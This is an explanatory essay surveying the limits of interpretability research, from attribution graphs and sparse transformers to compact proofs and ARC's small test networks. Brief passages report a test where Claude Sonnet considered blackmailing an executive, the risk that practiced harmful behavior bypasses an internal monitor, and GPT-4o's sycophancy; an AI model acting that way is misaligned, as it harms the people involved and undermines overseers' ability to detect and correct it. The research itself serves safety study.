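| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
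| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The transcoder itself also leaves a substantial error, which was 21.7% (normalized) for the largest Haiku version, with 30 million features. In the graph for a disguised request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led Haiku to refuse.

Attention patterns are another gap. In the "Aunt Sally" example, Haiku's graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the answer, but not why the model attended to it, which is the step that induction heads explain.

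Interventions on the original model partly confirm the graphs. The influence of one feature on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the activations of the original and replacement models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more useful for forming hypotheses than for predicting the exact effect of an intervention.

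Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Haiku and reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so this doesn't mean that they understood a quarter of the model. Even the successful cases are incomplete, and Ameisen and colleagues describe the published accounts as simplified. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several other groups have re-implemented the method for small open models, where they can now check it.

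### Transformers with few connections

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to understand from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

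They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a search removed as many parts as possible, replacing each one's activity with its average, while keeping the average loss at 0.15. That loss corresponds to a probability of about 86% (e^(−0.15)) for the right answer. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. By comparison, circuits that other researchers had built from autoencoder features could have hundreds of thousands of connections.

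The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP block detects quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the copied signal selects the matching closing mark.

A second circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text to determine whether a list is nested inside another. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. A single open bracket gives 0.1 over 10 tokens, so no fixed threshold can separate nested lists from unnested ones at every length. This explanation helped to predict that the full model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, which it did. The list of addition heuristics probably could not help to predict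 errors.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They consider it infeasible to build the most capable models this way, but hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. They spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits, which they had chosen because the circuits looked simple.

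Their results show that training can produce compact rules for these tasks, but there is less evidence that ordinary models contain the same rules. The best evidence is that long nested lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models may average over brackets too.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated the change into the dense model. This sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect. But the training had pushed the sparse model to match the dense one, so the experiment doesn't show that the two would develop the same circuit independently.

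*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many individual weights in sparse models had an explanation of their own, but this was not true of dense models, including Pythia-70m. A dense model might still contain the same rules spread over many weights, since one weight can take part in several circuits. Gao and colleagues leave open the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

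### The part of a model that it can put into words

Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measured a different share of a large model, namely how much of its activity represents concepts that the model is ready to put into words. The researchers studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

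J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the list of numbers for one token at that layer and h_final is the list at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The average covers a thousand prompts. From J_ℓ they obtained a direction for each word or word piece in the vocabulary. Moving the activations in that direction tends to make the model more likely to produce the word, either immediately or later.

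About 25 of these directions were typically active at once in the middle layers. Together they accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

The lens can read only 6–7% of the variation in a typical concept's representation, but this part has a disproportionate effect on what the model reports. The researchers asked Sonnet to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the internal representation of its choice for that of another item. Swapping only the part that the lens can read put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest.

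The researchers also removed the most active of these directions at every token. Sonnet could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions that require two steps of unwritten reasoning fell to nearly zero when they removed the directions across enough layers. Its accuracy on mathematical problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps.

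The lens shows which concepts are active but not the circuit that produced them, so the 10% figure doesn't measure how much of the model's computation people understand. The other 90% may still be explainable. The autoencoder features outside the readable part mostly represent syntax and other low-level information, which can have simple explanations.

One experiment shows that a model can use the same information whether or not it enters the readable part. When Sonnet continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer but not where the model broke its lines. Hasson and colleagues proposed direct fit to explain fast, automatic abilities, and line breaking seems to be one. But it requires an estimate of the line's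 length, so an automatic ability can still depend on a definite intermediate value.

A partial reading can be useful for safety. In a test of whether Sonnet would blackmail an executive, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "fake" before the model wrote anything. The researchers caution that a harmful behavior that is practiced enough might bypass the readable part.

### One token at a time

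Most circuit methods explain a single output token. A model writes by computing a score for every possible next token, choosing one, adding it to the text and running again. An attribution graph traces contributions to one of these scores. The graph is hard to extend past the choice of token, because a small change in the scores usually doesn't change which token is chosen, but occasionally it does, and then all the later text may change.

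Important behavior can span thousands of tokens, as when a model writes a proof or carries out a long task on a computer. Explaining a 2,000-token reply with one 55-node graph per token would take 110,000 nodes, many of them in graphs for commas and word endings. Even then, the graphs would not show why the model chose its overall plan. As with long multiplication, the procedure that connects the steps may be easier to find in the text than in any one graph.

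Autoencoders have a similar problem because they also work on one token at a time. With 100 active features per token, a 1,000-token message produces 100,000 feature activations to examine. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson tried averaging a model's activations over each message before training the autoencoder, which would reduce the number to about 100.

In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9, and the model answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest features for individual tokens were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a message 77% of the time. But they were worse for picking out the right message from ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95%. Averaging also discards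 the order of events, so it can help summarize a message but can't show how one step led to the next.

### Many explanations can pass the same tests

Some limits on circuit research have nothing to do with interpolation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests identify a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

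They found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers on their own. They then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, about 45,500 in total.

Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each either 0 or 1. Its activation is 0 when both are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. These activations fit two descriptions of the neuron, because it computes OR if everything above 0.5 counts as "on" and AND if the threshold is 1.5.

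Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR:

- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

For each candidate algorithm, researchers looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate values. They tested each match by changing those values in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network. In total, 159 matches passed every test, including some for each algorithm, so the causal tests did not settle which algorithm the network used.

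Larger networks had more interpretations. As the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

As with the clock and pizza algorithms, the question is which compact rule the network uses, not whether it has one.

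One reply is that a unique explanation may be unnecessary. If several explanations predict what a model will do and how to change it, any of them may be good enough. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but give the same predictions. This reply holds only for inputs and interventions on which the explanations agree, and they could differ on unusual ones.

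Stricter tests could also eliminate many of the candidates. The 85 circuits only had to work on their own, which shows that they are sufficient but not that the full network relies on them. A stricter test would require an explanation to account for every part of the network and show why the parts it omits don't matter. Choosing the smallest circuit is not enough, because a rival explanation may need only one more neuron.

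Sun and Toneva suggest a way to compare two models without settling on an explanation for either. They change parts of each model that don't affect its behavior on a task, then check whether the models can still be told apart by their internal representations. A score near 1 means they can't. For the sentences about John and Mary, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two families. If a large model matches a small one, researchers could study the small one instead.

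The XOR results may also not carry over to large models, which use their neurons for many tasks at once. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

### When finding a circuit is computationally hard

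Even a compact and unique circuit could be too hard to find. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which form 2¹⁴⁴ (about 2 × 10⁴³) subsets. Testing them all is impossible, so a practical method needs a shortcut.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of the circuit discovery problem have no efficient algorithm that works for every network, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. Some versions remain hard even if an approximate answer is enough. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) had reached a similar conclusion about understanding circuits, including those of brains, in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*.

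These are worst-case results, so they don't show how hard the problem is for the networks people actually train. Finding the best weights for a neural network is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet gradient descent regularly finds good ones. Developers can make circuits easier to find by training models with fewer connections, as Gao and colleagues did.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that some less demanding searches for circuits are tractable. For example, a researcher could test GPT-2's heads one at a time, removing each one if the behavior survives without it on a set of prompts. This takes 144 tests instead of 2¹⁴⁴. The remaining circuit may be larger than necessary, but it still produces the behavior on those prompts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to give automatically discovered circuits provable guarantees, which would make them more reliable than circuits tested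 only on samples.

The hardness results are another reason why a failed search is weak evidence that a network has no compact rule.

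## How short a faithful explanation can be

Even if researchers could find every circuit in a large model, the full account might be too long for anyone to use. This worry doesn't depend on interpolation, because a network made entirely of rules could still contain too many of them.

### The argument from size

In a May 2025 commentary for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce an advanced model's terabytes of weights to an explanation that a person could hold in short-term memory. They put such an explanation at about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If the reduction were possible, they add, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognizing a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

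They accept that researchers can compress a model considerably by identifying its core features, but they object that the compressed version loses the rare cases, in which no simple rule gives the right answer. "The car brakes for pedestrians" may be true of a driving system almost all the time, but it isn't enough to predict what the system will do about a person in a dinosaur costume. Risks often arise in such cases.

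Counting supports part of this argument. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8,000 different texts of that length, compared with 2^(8 trillion) one-terabyte files. Almost none of those files can have its own one-kilobyte description.

But training doesn't produce random files. The weights of the transformer that adds modulo 113 take up nearly a megabyte, although a few formulas describe most of what it does and one line of code could replace the whole network. Gradient descent produced a wasteful implementation of a short rule, so the size of the weights is a poor guide to how long an explanation has to be.

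A paragraph still can't faithfully explain a whole language model, because the model stores many facts that do not follow from one another. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 450 gigabytes of them. This argument from size is weaker against longer explanations, or against explanations of particular behaviors.

### Counting the exceptions

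Gauderis and colleagues express the trade-off with an idea from statistics called minimum description length. The total cost of describing a model's behavior is

L(behavior) = L(explanation) + L(behavior | explanation).

The first term is the length of the explanation, and the second is the length of the corrections needed to make the explanation match the model exactly.

Suppose a model gives one of ten answers to each of 1,000 questions. A plain table of its answers takes 1,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 3,322 bits. If a 100-bit rule predicts 990 of the answers, identifying the ten exceptions and giving the model's actual answers takes about 110 more bits. The total is 210 bits, about a sixteenth of the table. If the rule predicts only 800 answers, the corrections take about 1,350 bits. So even when a short explanation covers 80% of a model's behavior, a complete description can be more than two-fifths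 as long as the table.

Gauderis and colleagues propose choosing a minimum level of faithfulness and then looking for the simplest explanation that reaches it, rather than minimizing this sum. They propose this because researchers can inspect a model exactly. The rule that predicts 800 answers might be enough for someone who wants to steer the model, but someone who worries about rare cases needs nearly all the corrections, which may be much longer than the rule.

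A long explanation is also not necessarily a difficult one. A multiplication table for numbers up to 1,000 has a million entries, but a short rule generates all of them. A telephone directory can't be shortened this way, but it is easy to use because each reader needs only one line. A long list is hard to understand when its entries interact, like the addition heuristics in Llama, because nobody can work out an answer from one entry alone.

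Explaining one behavior is much easier than explaining all of them. The circuit that closes quotation marks in a sparse transformer has only 12 nodes, however many other circuits the model contains. But this holds only when "one behavior" means what the model usually does in a certain kind of situation. Never helping with a dangerous request is also one behavior, but showing that a model *never* does so requires accounting for every part of the model that could produce an exception.

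### Two optimistic replies

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to the claim that faithful explanations get longer as a system grows, until they are too long to be useful. Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and that biologists are not discouraged by their own task. If current methods of explanation fall short, Potts thinks researchers should look for better ones.

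Determinism doesn't guarantee a short explanation, since a program that prints a list of random telephone numbers is also deterministic. But a long explanation can still be useful. Explaining the human body takes a large library, in which a heart surgeon can find what matters for the heart without reading about the kidneys. An account of a language model could be useful in the same way, provided that its parts can be understood separately.

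Potts is less optimistic about results so far. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from the model's behavior and fixed it by changing its later training and its system prompt. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no role. Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing for now, and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

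The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is a bolder reply. It is the conjecture that people can understand everything important in a model's behavior or, in its weak form, most of what is important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare it to the universality of computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and perhaps any mind above some threshold can understand any other of the same class. They leave it to others to define these classes.

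The comparison also suggests a weakness, because simulation can be extremely slow. A person with enough paper could run a trillion-parameter model by hand. At one multiplication per second, computing a single token would take more than 30,000 years, and the person would probably understand nothing about the model at the end.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for human limits. In the strong version of their principle, people have sufficient time, memory aids and "good, concise explanations". With memory aids, nobody has to keep a whole explanation in mind, so the one-paragraph standard no longer applies. But the principle assumes that concise explanations exist, which is the point in dispute.

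### A long tail of small skills

The quantization model, which Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark proposed in 2023, shows how a network could be made of rules and still need a very long explanation. In this model, a network's abilities consist of many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. A few skills are useful all the time and most are useful rarely. The frequency of the k-th most used skill is proportional to

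k^−(1+α),

where α is a small positive number. Networks learn the most useful skills first, which would explain why larger models improve smoothly even though each skill arrives all at once.

If researchers explain skills in the same order, the share of the model's behavior that remains unexplained after n skills is roughly n^−α. With α = 0.1, as an illustration, progress looks like this:

| Skills explained | Share of all uses covered |
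|---|---|
| 1,000 | 53% |
| 1 million | 76% |
| 1 billion | 88% |

Halving the unexplained share takes 2^(1/α) = 1,024 times as many skills. Each could be a compact rule that applies to many inputs, unlike the stored labels in the long-tail argument for memorization. The premise that the network learns no rules would then be false, but a complete explanation would still be too long for people to read.

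The quantization model is a hypothesis, and real skills may overlap. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its "6 plus 9" feature for sums, astronomical tables and journal citations, so one entry in the explanation can cover several skills. This would make the explanation shorter, perhaps by a lot. Someone interested in a single rare skill needs only the entries for that skill, but first has to find out that the model has it.

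### Proofs as a test of explanations

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measured how much accuracy an explanation loses as it gets shorter. It used explanations of how a network works to prove that the network performs well. Understanding the network should make the proof shorter than one that checks every input.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network had one attention head and no MLP blocks. On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

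The networks had learned a short method in which the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. Given the sequence 12, 40, 39, 7, the head therefore puts about 77% of its attention on 40 and nearly all the rest on 39, so the network outputs 40.

In this work, a proof consists of a calculation on the weights and a general argument that the result can never be higher than the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They tried 102 strategies, including these:

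| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence and requires no understanding of how the network works. The cubic proof considers only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network is right on the relevant simple sequences, it is also right on the sequences that mix them, so there are only on the order of 64³ = 262,144 combinations to check. The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

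The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking all these combinations by finding the worst case for each part of the network separately. This loses accuracy when the worst cases can't occur together. Suppose the network's margin for the right answer is f + g, and both parts depend on the same number y. If y is 1, f is −10 and g is 10. If y is 2, both are 0. The margin is 0 in both cases, but adding the worst f (−10) to the worst g (0) gives −10, so the proof fails to show that the margin never falls below 0.

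Understanding the network can fix this. If g depends almost entirely on y, one can add g's average for each y to f before looking for the worst case. In the example, this gives the correct margin of 0. Gross and colleagues used this trick because their analysis had shown that several parts of the network hardly vary in one respect. It raised the average guarantee of the sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same number of operations.

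They also found that, among proofs of equal length, the guarantee was better for networks that matched the simplified description more closely. Proofs therefore test faithfulness, and they do so more strictly than ablations, because a proof assumes that the unexplained parts take the most damaging values instead of zeros or averages.

### Errors without structure

When Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the treatment of attention further, their guarantees became worthless. The network computes its attention scores by multiplying several matrices together. In the product, the component that tracks the size of a number is about 620 times as large as the next one, so keeping only that component causes little error. But a shorter proof would have to avoid computing the full product. When they instead simplified each matrix first and assumed the worst about how the discarded parts combine,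 the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

Random errors mostly cancel. A hundred independent errors of ±0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. Anyone who writes a proof has to allow for the worst case unless they can show why it doesn't happen. Gross and colleagues call such errors "structureless" because nobody knows of a pattern in them that would rule out the worst case. They suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer.

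A network may behave simply even if every proof that it does so is long. That would limit what we can guarantee about the network more than what we can understand about it. In one network, removing the part of attention that depends on a number's position left average accuracy essentially unchanged (99.93%, compared with 99.92% before). We can therefore ignore that part when predicting the network's answers, but a proof still has to bound its effect.

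Some of the parts left unexplained turn out to have structure. The max-of-four networks had no MLP blocks, which are harder to compress. Later, in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross examined the MLP block of networks that use the pizza algorithm. They found that each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, so the block approximates an integral. This describes in one sentence what had looked like a long list of separate contributions, and mathematicians know how to bound the error of such an approximation.

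### Full understanding of ten parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, offers them as test cases for explaining whole models. It says its researchers more or less fully understand a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432.

These statements depend on a definition of full understanding called surprise accounting. An event with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits. If a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly and nobody knows why, its success is as surprising as 1,000 correct coin tosses, or 1,000 bits. An explanation should reduce this number. But an explanation also relies on facts about the weights, and these can be surprising too. The total is

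surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The center calls an explanation a full understanding if this total is at most the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. Roughly, the explanation may not rely on more coincidences than training introduced into the network.

The 10-parameter network reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to give the position of the second-largest, which here means the smaller. It has two hidden units, which it updates after each number. The center's researchers also built a version by hand that is always right. Its hidden units end up as

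max(0, x₁ − x₀) and max(0, x₀ − x₁).

For the inputs 3 and 5, the first unit is 2 and the second is 0. The score for the first position is the first unit minus the second, or 2, and the score for the second position is −2. The network picks the first position, where the 3 is.

The trained network is a slightly imperfect version of this. The difference between its two scores has the form

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

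where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in different regions of the input space. It should be negative when x₁ is larger and positive when x₀ is larger. In four regions it always has the right sign, as long as the correct one of the two coefficients is larger. In the other two regions the coefficients have to be almost equal. The center's explanation consists of checking these facts:

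| Check | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten parameters, and whether each of four of them is above or below 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 bits |
| That the coefficients agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of two regions | 22 bits |
| **Total** | **40 bits** |

Each of the first 18 facts has two possibilities, so it counts as one bit. Agreement to 1 part in 2¹¹ counts as 11 bits, and it has to occur twice. Almost no surprise remains after these checks, because they imply an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹ ≈ 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating a rate this small by running the network would take tens of thousands of samples.

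The center thinks it plausible that training also supplied about 40 bits of optimization, mainly to make the coefficients nearly equal. It has not measured this number, so its conclusion that it has reached full understanding is a judgment even in the simplest case.

### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking every region works only for tiny networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The 32-parameter network, which finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy, has so many regions that the researchers used approximate symmetries between them to shorten the analysis. They could then estimate the network's accuracy from its weights about as efficiently as by sampling. They also built a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

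The 432-parameter network finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, using 16 hidden neurons. The researchers understand five of these fairly well. Two of them, neurons 2 and 4, keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the old sum of the pair, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. For the inputs 4, 9 and 7:

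| After reading | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The other three neurons build on this pair. One computes the largest number so far minus the newest number. The other two do the same, but each leaves one recent number out of the maximum. Leaving a number out helps find the second-largest. Leaving out 4 or 7 still gives a maximum of 9, but leaving out 9 lowers it to 7, which is the answer. A 22-neuron network that the researchers built by hand on this principle reached 99%.

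Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and the researchers could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those of the handmade one. Small errors in their descriptions also matter more for more complicated neurons. They therefore have a partial description of the network but no estimate of its accuracy derived from that description. They challenged others to find a method that uses the weights to estimate this accuracy and does as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Volunteers have since described more of the neurons and how the network encodes positions, but mostly by observing the network's activity rather than by deriving these descriptions from the weights.

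Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) describes a way to predict the average output of a network with random weights, the state in which training begins, without running the network. The method follows an approximate probability distribution through the layers. For a fixed depth, it is faster than sampling by a factor of the network's width. With four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It could also estimate the probability of some events that were a hundred times too rare for sampling to detect.

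The method depends on the weights being random, so it doesn't work on trained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the accompanying paper, predicts that a method for trained networks will need a record of how training changed them. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the plan, in which researchers would detect structure as training adds it and pass it as "advice" to an algorithm that estimates how often the model will fail catastrophically.

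The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) reported some progress with trained two-layer networks. But in June 2026, when the center opened a public contest on random networks, its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still called good estimates for trained networks challenging, "even for tiny models".

If this plan succeeds, people may not be able to read the resulting explanations. The center calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not" interpretability. An algorithm could use millions of facts about a model to calculate the risk of a particular failure, and a person would learn only the result. This might improve safety a great deal without helping people understand the model any better.

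A related conjecture from the same center is roughly that when a computation has a property too unlikely to be a coincidence, there is a reason for it that an algorithm can check efficiently. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) describes the conjecture as an attempt to measure the limits of interpretability. If true, it would provide something like Explanatory Optimism for machines, though the reason might still be too long for a person to follow.

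Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from complete explanations. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), reports that Google DeepMind's team has given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favor of solving particular problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar shift at Anthropic on December 3. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, since models increasingly reason without writing it down and investigators need to know why models misbehave. These are good reasons to change priorities, but they aren't evidence that full explanations are impossible.

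### Where the unexplained remainder comes from

The unexplained part of these small networks is unlikely to be a patchwork of local fits to training examples with no rule behind it, as the direct-fit view might suggest, because the networks can store so little. At 3.6 bits per parameter, if that estimate holds for such a small network, 432 parameters could store about 1,560 bits, or the answers to fewer than 500 questions with ten options each. Yet the network correctly answers 95.3% of new sequences, which can be generated without limit.

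The network also works far outside the range of its training data. Its neurons have no fixed offsets, so multiplying every input by 1,000 multiplies every score by 1,000 and leaves the answer, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged. The architecture guarantees this regardless of training, but a network with this property can't depend on new inputs being close to old ones.

Random networks have not been fitted to any data, so they can't interpolate among examples. Yet predicting their average output from the weights is difficult, and the center's methods still break down as the networks get deeper. At least part of the difficulty therefore comes from deep nonlinear computation itself.

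Noise left by training better explains the leftovers in the max-of-four networks, because the method these networks use is known, the leftovers are small, and removing some of them does no harm. The 10-parameter network is similar, since it differs from a perfect handmade network mainly by a slight mismatch between coefficients.

The 11 unexplained neurons in the 432-parameter network may contribute more than noise. The handmade network needs 22 neurons to do properly what the trained one does fairly well with 16, so the trained one may use a more compact method that nobody has recognized. One volunteer found that removing almost any neuron from the trained network greatly reduced its accuracy, which would be strange if most of the unexplained neurons contributed only noise.

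Weak methods are clearly part of the problem too. The trick with averages doubled a guarantee without changing the networks, and the rectangles in the modular-addition networks were there before anyone saw them. Cammarata makes a much broader claim of this kind in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers once found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network. Cammarata blames poor tools and flaws in the architecture, and reports that after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

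Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis about a less demanding kind of understanding. The center's researchers can describe in one sentence what neurons 2 and 4 do, but they still can't derive the accuracy of the network that contains them. The same gap could remain even if every neuron in a model had a clear label, because the labels would not show how their small errors combine.

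## Explaining a network by its data, training or representations

Instead of describing circuits, an explanation of a network's behavior can describe how training produced the network, which examples shaped an answer, or which broad concepts are active inside the model. Any of these might help where no short rule for the behavior exists. The brevity premise, that people can understand a network's behavior only through compact rules, overlooks these kinds of explanation.

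### A short recipe for a long result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, accept most of the brevity premise. They write that, so far at least, meaningful understanding requires a compact description, but they look for it in the recipe for the network rather than in its trained weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and students can understand those lines, though nobody can follow the millions of weights the network has after training.

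They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to never lose. Nobody has found a similar list for Go. They expect that it would have a long tail of less useful rules, so someone who knew only the most useful ones would still lack much of what a strong player knows. Everyday knowledge has a long tail too. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns often hold them, and one in a famous song is red. None of these facts follows from the others, so a network has to learn each of them from its training data.

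Like the glass-box reply, this approach explains a network by its architecture, objective and learning rule. Together with the training data and the random choices made in training, these determine every weight. The full description is therefore as long as the data, and the only general way to get an answer from it is to repeat the training. This approach helps with questions about how the network is trained, such as what a different objective would do, but it can't explain why a network mistook a particular balloon for a lamp.

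Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may find a better description of trained networks, a language in which people could write a good image recognizer without training it. The Alignment Research Center's handmade networks meet this standard, but only for tasks like finding the second-largest of ten numbers.

### Pictures made from patches

For some image generators, researchers can predict individual outputs from the training recipe and the data. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from training images. To generate a picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time.

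The best possible denoiser for a finite training set would be useless as a generator. Given a noisy image y, it would estimate the clean image as a weighted average of the training images xᵢ. Leaving out a factor that rescales the images, the weights are

wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the amount of noise and the weights sum to one. As the noise decreases, one weight approaches 1 and the process ends in a copy of that training image. Real models produce new pictures, so they must fall short of this ideal in some useful way.

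Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, derive the shortfall from two properties of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. The first is locality, meaning that the estimate for a pixel depends only on a patch around it. The second is translation symmetry, meaning that the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears. They worked out the best denoiser with both restrictions. It uses the same kind of average for each pixel separately:

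estimate for a pixel = Σₚ wₚ × (center pixel of training patch p).

The sum covers patches from every position in every training image, and wₚ depends on how similar patch p is to the pixel's surroundings. When all the noise is gone, each pixel equals the center pixel of the most similar training patch. Different parts of the picture can match different training images, so the result is a mosaic of their patches.

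The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. If six pixels in a patch are white (1) and three are black (0), its squared distance is 3 from the white training patch and 6 from the black one. The white training patch gets e³ ≈ 20 times as much weight at σ² = 0.5 and about 3 million times as much at σ² = 0.1, so the center pixel turns white. In a finished picture, every pixel has the majority color of the patch centered on it. If the edges wrap around, this is true of any picture made of sixteen vertical bands, each two pixels wide and either black or white. Such pictures alone account for 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible outputs from two training images.

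Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and the trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures, using datasets of handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs and faces. The median r², the share of variation in pixel values that the formula explains, was between 0.89 and 0.96. They had to take one quantity from the trained networks, the patch size, which shrinks as the noise decreases. They also adjusted the formula for image borders, and for one network trained on faces they compared only patches from the same position.

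The formula even reproduces particular faulty pictures. The networks trained on clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs or shirts with three arms. This type of error happens because the patches are less than about five pixels wide in the late stages, so one part of the picture can develop into a leg without any information about how many legs there already are.

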